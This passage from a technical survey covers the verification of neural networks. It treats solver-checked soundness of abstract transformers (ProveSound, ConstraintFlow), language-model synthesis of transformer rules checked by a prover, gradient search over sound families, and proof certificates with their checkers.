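- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x. Multiplying both sides by u − l and cancelling u·x leaves −l·x ≤ −l·u, which holds because −l is positive and x ≤ u.
- If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0, and the line is not negative because u > 0 and x ≥ l.

A solver such as Z3 can do this proof automatically by searching for numbers l, u and x that satisfy the assumptions and violate the conclusion. If none exist, the rule is sound for every ReLU in every network. If the designer mistypes a sign and writes u·(x + l)/(u − l), the solver can return l = −1, u = 1 and x = 1, where ReLU(x) is 1 but the line gives 0.

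*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language for writing transformers in a form that a program can translate into such queries. DeepPoly takes 13 lines in this language, compared with thousands of lines of C in an existing library. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) gave the language a formal semantics and a checker called ProveSound.

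The main difficulty is that a transformer has to be sound for networks of any shape. ProveSound therefore builds a *symbolic network* that contains only the unit under analysis, the units that feed into it, and any others that the rule mentions, all with unknown values, bounds and weights. It assumes that the existing bounds hold, adds the equation for the operation, computes the new bounds symbolically, and uses Z3 to check whether the unit's value can fall outside them.

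Back-substitution is a loop whose length depends on the network, so the designer must supply an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. For a lower bound, the invariant is that the current expression e never exceeds the unit's value n. It holds at the start, where e equals n, and each step substitutes linear bounds chosen so that e never increases. Z3 checks the start and one general step, which proves the invariant for any number of steps. The same argument covers a faster variant that stops back-substitution two layers back. Developers often make such changes to published methods, and the original proof may not cover them.

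The table gives the time in seconds that Z3 needed to prove some of the transformers sound. RefineZono combines zonotopes with a solver, Vegas adds a backward pass to DeepPoly, and Hybrid Zonotope is a zonotope variant.

| Method | ReLU | Weighted sum of up to 2,048 inputs | Maximum of up to 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.5 | 541 | 4 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | 1.5 | 890 | 197 |
| DeepZ | 0.5 | 855 | 365 |
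| RefineZono | 1.0 | 330 | 376 |
| Vegas, backward pass | 0.6 | 25 | – |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.0 | – | 11 |

These proofs cover networks with any number of layers, as long as no layer exceeds the stated size. A designer therefore needs to prove each transformer sound only once, rather than once per network. ProveSound can also prove a whole family of rules with one query. For example, it proves that every lower line λ·x with λ between 0 and 1 is sound for an unstable ReLU, which is the family α,β-CROWN searches.

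To test whether the checker finds mistakes, Singh and colleagues planted random errors in the rules, such as replacing plus by minus, max by min, or a lower bound by an upper one. The 2024 version caught all the errors planted in its tests, usually within a second for simple operations. The papers do not report an error in a published method, so they do not show how common mistakes are.

The printed DeepPoly rule uses the formula for unstable ReLUs whenever l ≤ 0 ≤ u, so the slope is undefined (0/0) when l = u = 0. This happens for a unit without a bias whose inputs are all switched off, and an implementation has to handle it separately.

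ProveSound's proofs assume real-number arithmetic, so they do not cover rounding errors. ProveSound also leaves out sigmoid and tanh, because their exponentials can make the queries undecidable. It checks the rule written in ConstraintFlow, not the separate code in the libraries that most people use.

### Writing transformers by machine

Once a program can check transformers, a less reliable program can propose them. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, ask a language model to write ConstraintFlow rules. In each round:

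1. The model receives a description of the operation, the abstract domain and the language, and proposes several rules.
2. A static checker looks for syntax and type errors, and a second model tries to repair them.
3. ProveSound tests each valid rule. If it proves one sound, the search ends.
4. Otherwise the system gives each rule a cost that measures how far it is from sound, and passes the best rule and its counterexamples to the next round.

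HardSigmoid, an activation that is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3, and stays there, illustrates the cost. One model proposed the line from (l, 0) to (u, 1) as both the lower and the upper bound. For l = −4 and u = 4, this line is x/8 + 1/2. At x = 3 it gives 0.875 where the function is 1, a violation of 0.125 for the upper bound. The system computes violations at sample points, gives more weight to steep parts of the function, and takes the largest result over several counterexamples, which gives a cost of 0.023 here. A sound pair is the upper line (x + 4)/7, through (−4, 0) and (3, 1), and the lower line (x + 3)/7, through (−3, 0) and (4, 1).

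Gu and colleagues prove that the search ends with a sound rule if every round lowers the cost by more than a fixed amount. With their setting of 0.0001, a starting cost of 0.023 would allow at most 230 such rounds. A language model may not lower the cost in every round, however, so the program also stops after a maximum number of attempts. Only ProveSound guarantees soundness, since a cost of 0 on sample points would not prove it.

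GPT-5 found a sound HardSigmoid rule without counterexamples, GPT-4o needed a few rounds of feedback, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed considerably more. Without the cost function, Llama 4 Maverick mostly produced valid but unsound rules.

Precision was measured as the share of correctly classified images that each rule could certify under small disturbances. For ReLU and HardTanh, GPT-5's rules gave the same figures as the handwritten ones, such as 85.57% on one nine-layer ReLU network. For HardSigmoid, which had no handwritten rule, the share ranged from 13% to 100% depending on the network. These percentages call for caution because the colour-image tests disturbed only one pixel, and because the main text gives 100% and the appendix 29% for a HardSigmoid network with the same description.

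Z3 cannot handle GELU, ELU or sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked those rules by hand. The published rule for GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, contains an error that an automatic check should catch. It wrongly assumes that GELU is monotonic, and so takes the function's values at the two ends of the input range as its numerical bounds. Like SiLU, GELU falls to a minimum below zero and then rises. For inputs from −1 to −0.5, the end values are about −0.159 and −0.154, but the function is about −0.170 at −0.75. The rule's two lines are sound, but its numerical range is not. If the tool uses the rule as printed, the figures for GELU networks, which reach 100%, are not yet certificates.

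A different approach searches only among sound outputs. *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2026) does this for ordinary programs, using domains such as octagons, which bound sums and differences of pairs of variables. One algorithm builds a family of sound outputs described by a few parameters, and a second searches the family by gradient steps, up to a limit the user sets.

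In one example, an analyser has to bound the new value of x after the assignment x = x − y, given that x ≤ 10, 1 ≤ y ≤ 11 and x − y ≤ −1. The last constraint means that the new x is at most −1. A widely used library computes the bound from only the ranges of x and y, which gives 10 − 1 = 9. This bound is too loose to prove the program's assertion that x never becomes positive.

A single parameter is enough to show why a search can be safe here. Both x − y ≤ −1 and x − y ≤ 9 are true, so

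x − y ≤ λ·(−1) + (1 − λ)·9

is true for every λ from 0 to 1. Gradient steps raise λ towards 1, and stopping early only gives a weaker bound. α,β-CROWN uses the same principle when it adjusts its lower lines. On the domains they tested, Gomber and colleagues reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than earlier methods. Here soundness rests on the theorem that the whole family is sound, and no solver has to check the individual outputs.

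### Certificates and proof checkers

Even when the rules are sound, the program that applies them can have bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature verifier directly is close to infeasible, because such tools are large and run on many platforms. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program, the *proof checker*, can check. When a property fails, the proof is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a proof of safety is more complicated.

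For a ReLU network with fixed on-off states, the certificate can be a short list of numbers. Take the credit network with amount c and age a between 0.4 and 0.6, where x11 is off and the other hidden units are on. A denial would require

1.25c + 0.64a > 1.24.

Multiplying c ≤ 0.6 by 1.25 and a ≤ 0.6 by 0.64, then adding, gives 1.25c + 0.64a ≤ 1.134. This contradicts the denial condition, so no denial is possible. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1.25 and 0.64, and 1 for the denial condition. A checker can verify them with a few multiplications, even if finding them took a sophisticated solver. The checker also needs a certificate for each on-off state. For x11, the largest possible sum is 0.99·0.6 − 0.31·0.4 − 0.63 = −0.16, so the unit is off.

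*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing such multipliers as exact fractions, so the checker never rounds. It proves that a system with d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, which matches the three found here for two variables. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking time grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and with the size of the fractions. A complete proof may still be very large, because it needs a certificate for every case the verifier split off.

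Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, try to shrink the proofs by first shrinking the network. They use CORA, a toolbox for computing reachable sets, to remove groups of units with similar ranges and to account for their effect with an interval in the next layer's bias. In the region above, x22 lies between 0.12 and 0.39 and enters the margin with weight 0.07, so one can delete it and write

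margin = 1.16·x21 − 0.90 + e, with e between 0.008 and 0.028.

This smaller network still has a margin of at least 0.15. The complete proof has two parts. The first shows that the smaller network covers everything the original can do, and the second shows that the smaller network has the property. Verifiers such as Marabou can already produce the second part once the interval bias has been turned into an ordinary query. The first part is new and has to show, for example, that x22 stays in its range.

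Producing proofs is slow, so the algorithm first runs a fast verifier without them. It generates both parts of the proof only after the smaller network passes. If the smaller network fails on an input that the original handles correctly, the algorithm restores some detail. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and leave measurements of proof size and speed for later.

A checker reduces how much its user has to trust, but the user still has to trust the checker's own code, the translation of the property into inequalities, and the match between the network in the certificate and the deployed one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point numbers. Researchers have since built a certified checker, the first for neural networks according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic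 Code*, so its soundness no longer depends on ordinary code review.

*TorchLean* (2026) defines networks inside the proof assistant Lean and checks bounds from outside solvers against those definitions. It keeps a model of rounding for proofs separate from an executable model of floating-point arithmetic, and it states that its proofs do not cover the arithmetic of real hardware. Rebuilding all of α,β-CROWN in Lean is still under way.

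### From the collecting semantics to the code

The evidence for each link in the chain, from the mathematical description of a network to a running verifier, is uneven.

| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| from the collecting semantics to the parallel semantics for fairness | paper proofs, of which the 2020 paper prints one direction |
| the overlap test and Libra's backward pass | paper proofs |
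| transformers for ReLU and similar activations | Z3 proofs over real numbers, for layers of bounded size |
| the claim that ProveSound's symbolic network covers every real one | a paper proof |
| transformers for GELU, ELU and sigmoid in the synthesis work | checks by hand, with an error in the one for GELU |
| one particular "yes" from a verifier that produces proofs | a certificate that a separate program checks |
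| the deployed network's arithmetic | a paper proof, if the order of operations is known |

The two-copy encoding could be the quickest route to a machine-checked certificate of dependency fairness, because a verifier that produces proofs, such as Marabou, could in principle output a certificate for that query. A short hand proof would still be needed to show that, with a fixed rule for ties, the two copies always agree if and only if the network is fair. A certificate for Libra would need more, because a checker would have to confirm that the polyhedra for each class cover all of that class's inputs and that the projections for different classes do not overlap.
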